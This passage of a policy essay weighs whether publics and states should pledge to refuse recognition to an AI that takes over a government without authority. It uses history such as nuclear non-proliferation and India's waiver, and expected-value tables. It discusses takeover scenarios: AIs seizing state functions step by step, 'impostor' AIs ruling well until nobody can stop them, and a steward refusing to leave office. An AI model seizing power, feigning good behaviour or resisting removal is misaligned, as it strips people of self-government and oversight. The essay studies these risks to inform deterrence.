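| Aimed at unpopulated land | 28% | 60% |
| Aimed at undefended land | 31% | 60% |

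*The Return of Conquest?* (2022) credits the overall decline of conquest to a norm, but Dan Altman is sceptical of that explanation. Mark Zacher had found that only 27% of territorial conflicts in the second half of the twentieth century redistributed land, compared with 67% to 90% in earlier periods. When Altman coded the conflicts consistently, the 27% rose to 59%. He thinks conquest changed because states became more anxious to avoid war. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes how challengers now tend to seize a small area and then try to keep the peace.

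O'Mahoney explains the same figures differently, arguing that states moved towards seizures that look less like conquest because other governments would no longer accept conquest. The table fits both explanations, since taking an empty island is less likely to start a war and less likely to look like conquest. It's hard to see how the data alone could show which is right.

People who want to deter the launch of a governing AI should expect it to happen in small steps. An AI could take over tax collection in March and the border police in June, each time with a minister's signature, and no single step might seem worth a trade war. Slides published by NSI (2018), an American research company, warn that a clear declared policy is "no panacea" against faits accomplis. They recommend tripwires, such as the Western garrison in Cold War West Berlin. The garrison was too small to stop the Soviet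 army, but taking the city would have meant killing American soldiers.

A rough equivalent would be to give independent officials, some of them foreign, a key that any AI would need to command the police or move public money. Anyone launching a governing AI would then have to override those officials openly. According to the slides, tripwires can provoke the other side and may not be worth their risks. Many countries would also object to giving foreigners such a key.

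Recognition might also affect how many states attempt conquest. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) predicted that other powers may be more tempted to conquer if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine, particularly if it wins international recognition for them. But Altman's data give some reason to doubt that most would-be conquerors seek recognition.

### A fixed date for nuclear weapons

Governments tried to accept the existing nuclear powers without accepting new ones. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology.

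The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. States began signing eighteen months after that date, so nobody could rush to test a bomb in time to qualify. A future deadline would have given governments a reason to hurry. The treaty could recognise the five existing arsenals without calling them deserved, and it committed their owners to negotiate towards disarmament.

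States could set a similar cutoff date for governing AIs now, while none exists, so nobody would qualify. Setting one after the first launch would be more dangerous. If laboratories expected the world to accept the first governing AI and then rule out any others, the first launcher in the earlier example would get 50 from success and a later one at most 30, so coming first would be worth at least 20 more. The five nuclear powers built their bombs without knowing that such a date was coming, but laboratories that know this history could anticipate one.

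### How India gained acceptance without the status

India never signed the treaty. It exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974, and other countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control nuclear exports. India tested weapons openly on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May.

*Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* condemned India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests. It called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and urged them to join the non-proliferation treaty "without delay and without conditions". It also recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The UN Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously but attached no sanctions, and it only encouraged other states to block exports that could help the two programmes.

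The United States did impose sanctions. It began easing them within months and lifted most of them in September 2001, when it wanted support in the region after the attacks on New York and Washington. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would work towards full civilian nuclear cooperation with India. India agreed to separate its civilian and military reactors, open the civilian ones to international inspection and continue to refrain from testing. It did not have to give up its weapons or join the treaty.

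The agreement needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules barred most nuclear sales to countries that did not put all their nuclear sites under inspection. The group decides by consensus, so any one of its 45 members could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out almost to the end but gave way under heavy American pressure, and the group granted the exemption on 6 September 2008. The refusal failed even though it needed only one member to hold out, while the coalition discussed earlier would need every state to keep its pledge.

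India is still not a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group stalled, largely because China objected. But it can buy uranium and reactors abroad while keeping its nuclear weapons.

How much this should encourage a launcher depends on whether the wait is counted from 1998 or 1974. The waiver came about ten years after the 1998 tests, and a ten-year wait, as calculated earlier, puts the launch threshold at about 71%. If the wait is counted from 1974, it was 34 years. At the same discount rate, acceptance after that long is worth only about 2 to the directors, and the threshold is 76%, almost as high as if nobody ever accepted them.

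### Whether the waiver rewarded defiance

Critics, including arms-control groups and former President Jimmy Carter, objected that India was getting the treaty's main benefit without accepting its limits on weapons. Brazil, South Africa and many others had given up nuclear weapons or the option of building them, while India had kept its own and gained access to the same trade. Critics also argued that importing uranium for power stations would leave India more of its own supply for bombs, and that other countries might conclude that a determined government could keep its weapons and still gain access to the trade if it waited.

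Defenders replied that India had never signed the treaty and so had not broken it. They said India had not sold weapons technology abroad, as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had, and that decades of isolation had failed to disarm it. They also argued that more inspections were better than fewer. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the international agency responsible for those inspections, supported the deal.

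The defenders' first point would not help a launcher, who would have broken its own country's constitution. But the argument that isolation had failed would easily apply to a governing AI. After ten years under a steward, people could say that refusing to accept it had changed nothing and that they might as well accept it in return for some safeguards.

The predicted rush did not follow, and no country is known to have started a weapons programme because of India's waiver. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it, though China built it more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, after Bush and Singh's announcement, but it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and had been working on a bomb for years.

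This is weak evidence that leniency is harmless. Only a few countries could have started a programme in those years, and most depended on allies who would have punished them for it. India was also unusual, a large democracy that Washington wanted as a counterweight to China. A small country could not count on the same treatment, but a steward might, because it would have even more to offer than India did.

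### Threats that work before anyone starts

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when the US Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law. Sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, so they look nearly useless if we judge them only by the countries that faced them.

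Suppose ten governments would each build a nuclear bomb if they faced no penalty. The threat of sanctions deters eight of them. The other two decide they can bear the sanctions and go ahead. Anyone who looks only at countries under sanctions will see two failures and no successes, although the threat worked in eight cases out of ten. Researchers call this distortion a selection effect.

*Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014) finds that states dependent on the United States, which had the most to lose, became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the US sanctions policy was in place. Miller reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. He allows that sanctions can also stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being punished. One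 of his cases is Taiwan, which abandoned its programme under American pressure.

States that depend on the United States often have its military protection, so they have less need of a bomb. That could explain part of the pattern, though some of them, including South Korea and Taiwan, faced serious threats and still did not build one. In ISSF's scholarly roundtable on Miller's later book, one reviewer, Julia MacDonald, called his case for the role of sanctions convincing.

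His finding also fits Pakistan, where American policy wavered. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's nuclear work, resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan useful, and cut it off again in 1990, after the Soviets had left. By then Pakistan could build a bomb. Miller (2019) advises governments to put nuclear issues ahead of other disputes with a country and to lift sanctions promptly once it makes a deal.

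This is the best evidence here for a pledge against launchers. The records of the African Union and India mostly show what governments did after someone had defied them, so those records may understate how many people never tried. This evidence also strengthens the case for making the pledge early, while laboratories still depend on other people.

Deterring countries from building nuclear weapons can succeed without stopping everyone, since eight fewer arsenals is a great improvement even if two countries go ahead. With a governing AI, a single launch may be enough to make deterrence fail. Suppose eight cautious laboratories each have a 10% chance of launching and two determined ones each have a 50% chance, all independently. The chance of at least one launch is about 89%. If a pledge to refuse any such AI stopped all eight cautious laboratories, the chance would fall only to 75%. If the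 two determined laboratories also had just a 10% chance each, the same pledge would cut the risk from 65% to 19%. The value of the pledge therefore depends heavily on whether any laboratory is determined enough to ignore it.

### A ruler that can change its subjects' lives

The Soviet Union had half a century to make the Baltic peoples accept its rule. It deported more than 200,000 people, ran the schools and newspapers, and brought in workers from elsewhere. Latvians fell from about three-quarters of Latvia's population before the war to 52% in 1989. Yet about three-quarters of voters supported independence in Latvia's March 1991 vote, including many who were not ethnic Latvians.

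This suggests that long rule does not always produce consent. But Soviet rule also left people poorer than their neighbours in Finland, and many families remembered the deportations. Under a steward, people would have grown richer and healthier, and parents might have no such grievance to pass on. An AI that governed badly could perhaps get the same result by controlling what people read.

Other countries would also find it harder to keep refusing a steward. India had to grow for decades before Washington wanted it as a customer and partner badly enough to rewrite the rules. An AI offering new medicines could reach that point within months. By contrast, Turkey invaded northern Cyprus in 1974 and is still the only state to recognise the government there, which cannot trade directly with the European Union. Outsiders can refuse indefinitely when a territory is small and they need nothing from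 it.

In the longest refusals, foreign governments also had somebody else to recognise. Baltic diplomats kept their offices, and the Republic of Cyprus kept its seat at the United Nations. If a launch displaced an elected parliament, foreign governments could host its members and reserve the country's frozen assets for them. Citizens would then have a lawful government to return to, provided its members had successors after ten or twenty years and the AI did not persuade them to give up their claim. A country outside the AI's control would also have to take them in.

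## What refusal would cost if the governing AI ruled well

Western governments gave up very little by refusing to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Refusing to recognise a governing AI that rules well could lead to much greater losses, both for countries that want to trade with it and for the people it governs. Whether a pledge to refuse is worth those losses depends on how many launches it prevents and who would have carried them out.

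### What people would lose

Suppose the laboratory's AI designs a malaria vaccine in its second year in power. A country that doesn't recognise the AI's government can't accept its safety certificates, so it repeats the trials, and children die of malaria in the meantime. The country also has no agreed way to exchange warnings with the AI about a new virus or settle a fishing dispute with it. These losses would grow as the AI's science advanced further beyond the country's own.

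At home, two governments might claim the same people. The old parliament could keep passing laws from abroad while the AI's courts enforced different ones. A couple who divorced in one of those courts might still be married in France if France refused to recognise the AI's government, and a farmer who paid his taxes to the AI might worry that a restored government would bill him again. States can limit this harm. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised them to treat South Africa's rule over Namibia as illegal but still recognise the births, deaths and marriages it registered there, because ignoring those records would hurt the inhabitants.

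A governing AI that cared about consent might resign if people refused to accept it. After ten years of its rule, though, there might be nobody ready to run the hospitals and the power grid, and rival parties or generals might fight for control. The forum post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions in the meantime, because AIs are likely enough to hand decisions back. Whoever launches a governing AI has little reason to follow that advice, because working ministries would make the AI easier to remove.

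Or the steward might stay because it had concluded that more people would die if it left. It would then have to collect taxes from people who thought they owed it nothing, and perhaps jail some of them. Its rule would be harsher, partly because they had refused to accept it.

The loss from refusal also depends on what the AI replaced. Bales remarks in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from people losing democratic control. If people refused the AI's rule and it handed power back to a parliament, the country might lose some growth but regain self-government, whereas handing power back to the dictator would be a disaster.

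### Refusing for ever, for a few years or until a vote

In the earlier example, a steward's rule was worth 100 to a public that accepted it, and refusing the steward would lose 30 of that. If that loss built up evenly over thirty years, a five-year refusal would lose only 5. But it would also deter less than permanent refusal. Like Guinea's suspension, a refusal that short raises the launch threshold only from 67% to about 69%, while permanent refusal raises it to 77%.

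The public could instead refuse to accept the AI until it won a new mandate in a vote that it could lose and would obey. A steward might agree to such a vote within a year, and people would then lose very little by refusing. If the AI never agreed, the public would keep refusing it and would have good reason to suspect it.

This version could deter launches better than permanent refusal. If the launcher expects a 50% chance of losing the vote and all its power, the threshold rises to 80%, the same as for a launcher facing the African juntas' even chance of being forced out. But directors who controlled the AI would skip the vote, since ruling without acceptance is worth 30 to them. The vote deters them only if they expect the AI to insist on holding it.

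Rost recounts that the Senate of the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, to preserve the constitution and not to change it. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because the dictator was not much stronger than the people watching him and would have suffered for staying on. A superintelligence might face no consequences for staying, so a term limit would depend on its willingness to leave.

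### How many launches a pledge must prevent

An example helps show when a pledge does more good than harm. Suppose that without a pledge, there is a 30% chance that somebody launches a governing AI, and that any such AI has a 60% chance of being a steward and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that, compared with no launch, a steward that people accept is worth 100 to the public and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. A launch is then worth −340 on average (60% of 100, minus 40% of 1,000), so a 30% chance of one is worth −102.

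If the public keeps a pledge to refuse, a steward is worth only 70 and a launch is worth −358, which is 18 less than if the public accepted. With a 30% chance of a launch, a pledge that deterred nobody would therefore leave the public 5.4 worse off. To break even, the pledge has to lower that chance to about 28.5%, which means preventing about 5% of launches. If it prevented half of them, the public would gain about 48.

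The 5% is the extra cost that refusal adds to an average launch (18) divided by the whole cost of a launch under refusal (358). The 30% chance of a launch cancels out, but the other assumptions matter a great deal:

| Assumptions | Launch, if people accept a steward | Launch, if they refuse | Share of launches the pledge must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −340 | −358 | 5% |
| Refusing a steward costs 60 | −340 | −376 | 10% |
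| Refusing a steward costs 200, through disorder or coercion | −340 | −460 | 26% |
| A catastrophe costs 200 | −20 | −38 | 47% |
| 90% chance of a steward | −10 | −37 | 73% |
| 95% chance of a steward | +45 | +16.5 | The pledge always loses |

With the first set of figures, the pledge needs to deter only a small share of launches. If the African Union's stance caused even a tenth of the fall in coup attempts, a similar effect on launchers would be enough. If the threat of refusal stopped about a quarter of launches, it would be worth making even if carrying it out left people worse off than if nobody had launched.

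The case for a pledge fails in the bottom rows. When the chance of a steward is above about 91%, a launch is good for the public on average. At 95%, it is worth 45, and deterring it loses that value.

### If only careful launchers listen

A pledge could prevent many launches and still do harm. Suppose half of the 30% chance comes from careful laboratories whose AIs have a 95% chance of being stewards, and half from reckless ones whose AIs have a 25% chance. The average is still 60%. A careful launch is worth 45 to the public, and a reckless one is worth −725.

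If the pledge deters every careful laboratory and no reckless one, it prevents half of all launches, ten times the share that seemed necessary. Yet the public's expected loss rises from 102 to about 110, because the public loses the launches that would probably have gone well and also refuses the few stewards that reckless laboratories happen to produce.

But this objection holds only if reckless laboratories are almost completely indifferent to the pledge. If the pledge also stopped about 7% of reckless launches, it would do as much good as harm, because each of those launches does so much damage.

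If the pledge deters people only by making success less rewarding, it won't stop the launcher in the earlier example from going ahead with a 95% chance of success, which is well above its threshold of 77%. It will stop launchers whose chances lie between 67% and 77%. The public is better off without those launches, because even one with a 77% chance of success is worth −153 to the public.

But a launcher that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, as the public does, has a threshold of about 95% with acceptance and 97% without. A pledge would change its decision only between those thresholds, where the public would gain from the launch. The pledge could also deter laboratories that respect the public's wishes, whatever their odds. So the worry about losing the best launches is reasonable, and it applies most to launchers with the best motives.

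One reply is that a careful laboratory can ask for authority, so the public loses the benefit only if it says no or answers too late. Asking could also make a steward more likely, since a parliament would presumably demand outside tests. If those tests raised the chance of a steward from 95% to 98%, an authorised launch would be worth 78 instead of 45. In the example with two kinds of laboratory, the pledge would then break even if about two-thirds of the careful ones got permission.

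The other reply is that the 95% is the laboratory's own estimate. If the true figure is 85%, the launch is worth −65. The public breaks even at 91%, so the launch is a loss if the laboratory's estimate is more than about four points too high. The unilateralist's curse makes such errors more likely among laboratories that actually launch. If the public can't check the estimate, it has little reason to regret deterring the laboratory.

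### The case for handing over to reflective AIs

The figure of 100 may be far too low for a steward. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, which published it as a personal post. He wants AIs that reason carefully about ethics and change their minds in response to good arguments, because AIs that locked in present human values would also lock in present mistakes.

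Adelstein expects such AIs to make better decisions than people do. Developers could make them more compassionate and scrupulous than evolution has made us. The AIs could also understand problems that human experts can't, and decide quickly enough to keep up when technology is changing faster than governments can respond.

Nearly every past society accepted something that now looks monstrous, such as slavery or torture, so he thinks ours probably does too. He suggests that people may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, and may one day neglect the suffering of digital minds (conscious AI systems), which could vastly outnumber humans.

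Adelstein argues against keeping people in charge with AIs as their advisers. He says that people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike, and that the most important corrections would be the ones they liked least. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He responds to the complaint that people would lose their say by arguing that democracies already leave most decisions to representatives and don't let children vote. He adds that if digital minds matter, excluding them from government would disenfranchise far more beings than taking most decisions away from humans.

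He also guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories might be worth less than a tenth of the best possible one. An undirected future, which he expects if people stay in charge, might be worth less than a tenth of the compromise future. Taken literally, these guesses would overturn the calculation above. If extinction is worth 0, the undirected future 1 and the best future 100, launching would be better than leaving people in charge for ever if it had more than a 1% chance of reaching the best future. Deterring launchers would then nearly always be a terrible mistake.

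Adelstein doesn't draw that conclusion, and it doesn't follow if people might lawfully hand over power later. If waiting leaves a 50% chance of an authorised AI that is just as good, launching one today makes sense only if it has at least a 50% chance of success. If a lawful handover is 90% likely, the launch must be about 90% likely to succeed. Adelstein thinks AIs will probably end up making most decisions in the long run whatever people do now. If he is right, there is little to gain by seizing power early.

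His conditions would also rule out the laboratory in the opening case. Before any handover, he wants strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, a record of good decisions on smaller matters such as running a company, and a period in which people make the big decisions with AI advice. To prevent power grabs, he suggests that governments require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before taking over. If the handover comes early, he wants a legal process for people to take power back. In its podcast with him, Forethought lists elected AI representatives and political rights for digital minds among the forms a handover could take. Either could come about through ordinary law.

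Still, his argument gives a reason to word the pledge narrowly. He worries that trying to prevent a handover now will make one less likely ever to happen. A campaign against AIs that seize power could easily become a campaign against any AI in government, and the public might then lose a steward that had asked permission.

### Whether a friendly master is still a loss

Another objection is that the figure of 100 is too high, because rule without authority is bad for people even when it goes well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination to superintelligence. A kind owner may let a dog run free but can end that freedom at any time, and people under a friendly AI would be in the same position. Citizens are free under a government only if it has to justify itself to them and they can stop it when they are not convinced. Their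 ultimate check is the power to overthrow it, which Sparrow doubts they would have over a superintelligence.

He thinks that in daily life people would try to please the AI, as pets try to please their owners, and would find it harder to plan because they would always have to consider how it might react. Pettit's test of equal standing is whether citizens can look one another in the eye, and nobody could pass that test with a superintelligence.

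Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere with anyone at any time, and nobody could overthrow him. Luck argues that anyone who would still like such a God to exist must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free.

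Luck asks the reader to compare two futures. In both, a friendly AI gives humanity technologies that make it rich, idle and frightened of losing its luxuries, and people plan to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In the first future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and the attack destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future, although the AI dominates people there. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while still allowing someone to stop them when that is right. His example is parents' power over their children. He would not have anyone interfere with a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but he would have someone stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

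The argument works better for an AI that could intervene than for one that governs. Luck's ideal dominator leaves people as free as possible, and an AI that prevented wars while a parliament ran the schools would leave them freer than an AI that ran everything. A governing AI would therefore have to show that it needed to take over the ministries too. Luck also says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

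Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) go further in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, calling his approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works and even more so if they don't. The second possibility seems more serious for a public deciding whether to recognize the AI, because people who don't understand it can't tell whether it is interfering for the right reasons.

If Sparrow is right that domination is a real loss, careful launches are worth much less to the public. Suppose domination reduces the value of a steward from 100 to 60. A launch with a 95% chance of success is then worth 7 to the public instead of 45, and the chance of success must be about 94% for the public to break even. The public would lose very little from a pledge that deterred such a launch.

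Sparrow's argument is less help to people deciding whether to keep the pledge. People lose their freedom at the launch, because the AI then has power over them, and refusing to recognize it restores that freedom only if the AI steps down. People who refused a steward that stayed in power would be just as dominated and would also go without the trade. They might gain some self-respect by not pretending its rule was rightful, but that is a different good from freedom.

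### What ten good years would prove

All these calculations assume that people could recognise the steward. But when the public makes its pledge, there is no AI to examine, and even after ten years people would have only a record to judge by.

Suppose that 60% of governing AIs are stewards and the rest are impostors, which have other goals but may behave well until nobody can stop them. If half of the impostors behave well for ten years, 75% of the AIs with a clean record are stewards. If 90% of the impostors do, that share falls to about 63%, barely above the original 60%.

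Whether being 75% sure is enough depends on what people give up by recognising the AI. Suppose refusal keeps an off switch and foreign sanctions in place, and these would stop an impostor. If refusing a steward does 30 units of harm and recognising an impostor does 1,000, people should recognise the AI only if they are about 97% sure it is a steward. But if refusal would do nothing to stop an impostor, people lose nothing by recognising the AI, so they may as well do so in case it is a steward.

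A defender of the AI could reasonably argue that ten years of kind rule with unchecked power are strong evidence that the AI really is kind, since an impostor has no reason to pretend once nobody can threaten it. That seems right, but an AI that could still lose its power does have a reason to pretend, so its good record is weaker evidence while refusal could still help against an impostor.

A clean record can also be luck. An AI with a 5% chance each year of making a disastrous mistake would have about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. It might never have faced a pandemic or a war that would have exposed the fault. Even if the AI really was a good steward, its success wouldn't show that the laboratory was right to launch it, since reckless decisions sometimes turn out well.

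Other evidence could help. Adelstein mentions interpretability research, which tries to work out an AI's motives from its internal workings, and careful observation of how it behaves when the stakes are high and it could misbehave. He also suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI reasons about ethics better than the best of them. But he concedes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified.

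That concession matters because he expects a morally reflective AI to do things that people oppose. Suppose the AI spends a tenth of the national budget on relieving the suffering of wild animals and says that people would agree if they thought about it longer. An impostor diverting the money to its own ends could give the same explanation. The AI might be sincere and still not be a steward, because a steward rules in the interest of the people it governs, and these people would be paying to benefit wild animals.

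### An exception for proven stewards

The obvious compromise is to refuse any AI that takes power without authority unless it proves to be a steward. The public could still threaten to refuse tyrants without having to give up a good ruler.

But acceptance mattered to the launcher only if the AI ruled well. If the proof were perfect, every successful launcher in the earlier example would get the full 50, and the threshold would return to 67%, the same as with no pledge. A demanding test that half of all stewards failed would raise it only to about 71%.

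The public can use the same calculation as before to decide whether to allow the exception. An average launch is worth −340 to the public with the exception and −358 without it, so the public is better off closing the exception if that would prevent more than about 5% of launches.

The exception's one real advantage is that it rewards launchers for building a steward. Under a blanket refusal, a laboratory that has decided to launch gets no more recognition for an AI that serves the public than for one that serves the directors. If the exception made launchers careful enough to raise the chance of a steward from 60% to 70%, a launch would be worth −230 instead of −358. The exception would then help the public unless it increased the number of launches by more than about 56%. Nobody knows whether it would make launchers more careful. A laboratory racing a rival might not have time to take more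 care, and it might find fooling the test easier.

It makes a large difference whether the AI is tested before or after the launch. A laboratory that can prove beforehand that its AI is a steward doesn't need the exception, because it can take the proof to parliament and ask for a mandate. Launching without that proof is a gamble with other people's lives, and an exception granted ten years later would reward the laboratory for winning that gamble.

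That leaves cases where a laboratory has nobody legitimate to ask for permission, or no time to ask. A laboratory in a dictatorship can't get honest permission from the dictator, and one that expects a rival to launch a dangerous AI next week can't wait for a referendum. An exception limited to such cases would have to depend on facts outsiders could check, such as whether the country had held a free election in the previous ten years. A claim that a rival was about to launch would be much harder to check, and any laboratory in a race could make it.
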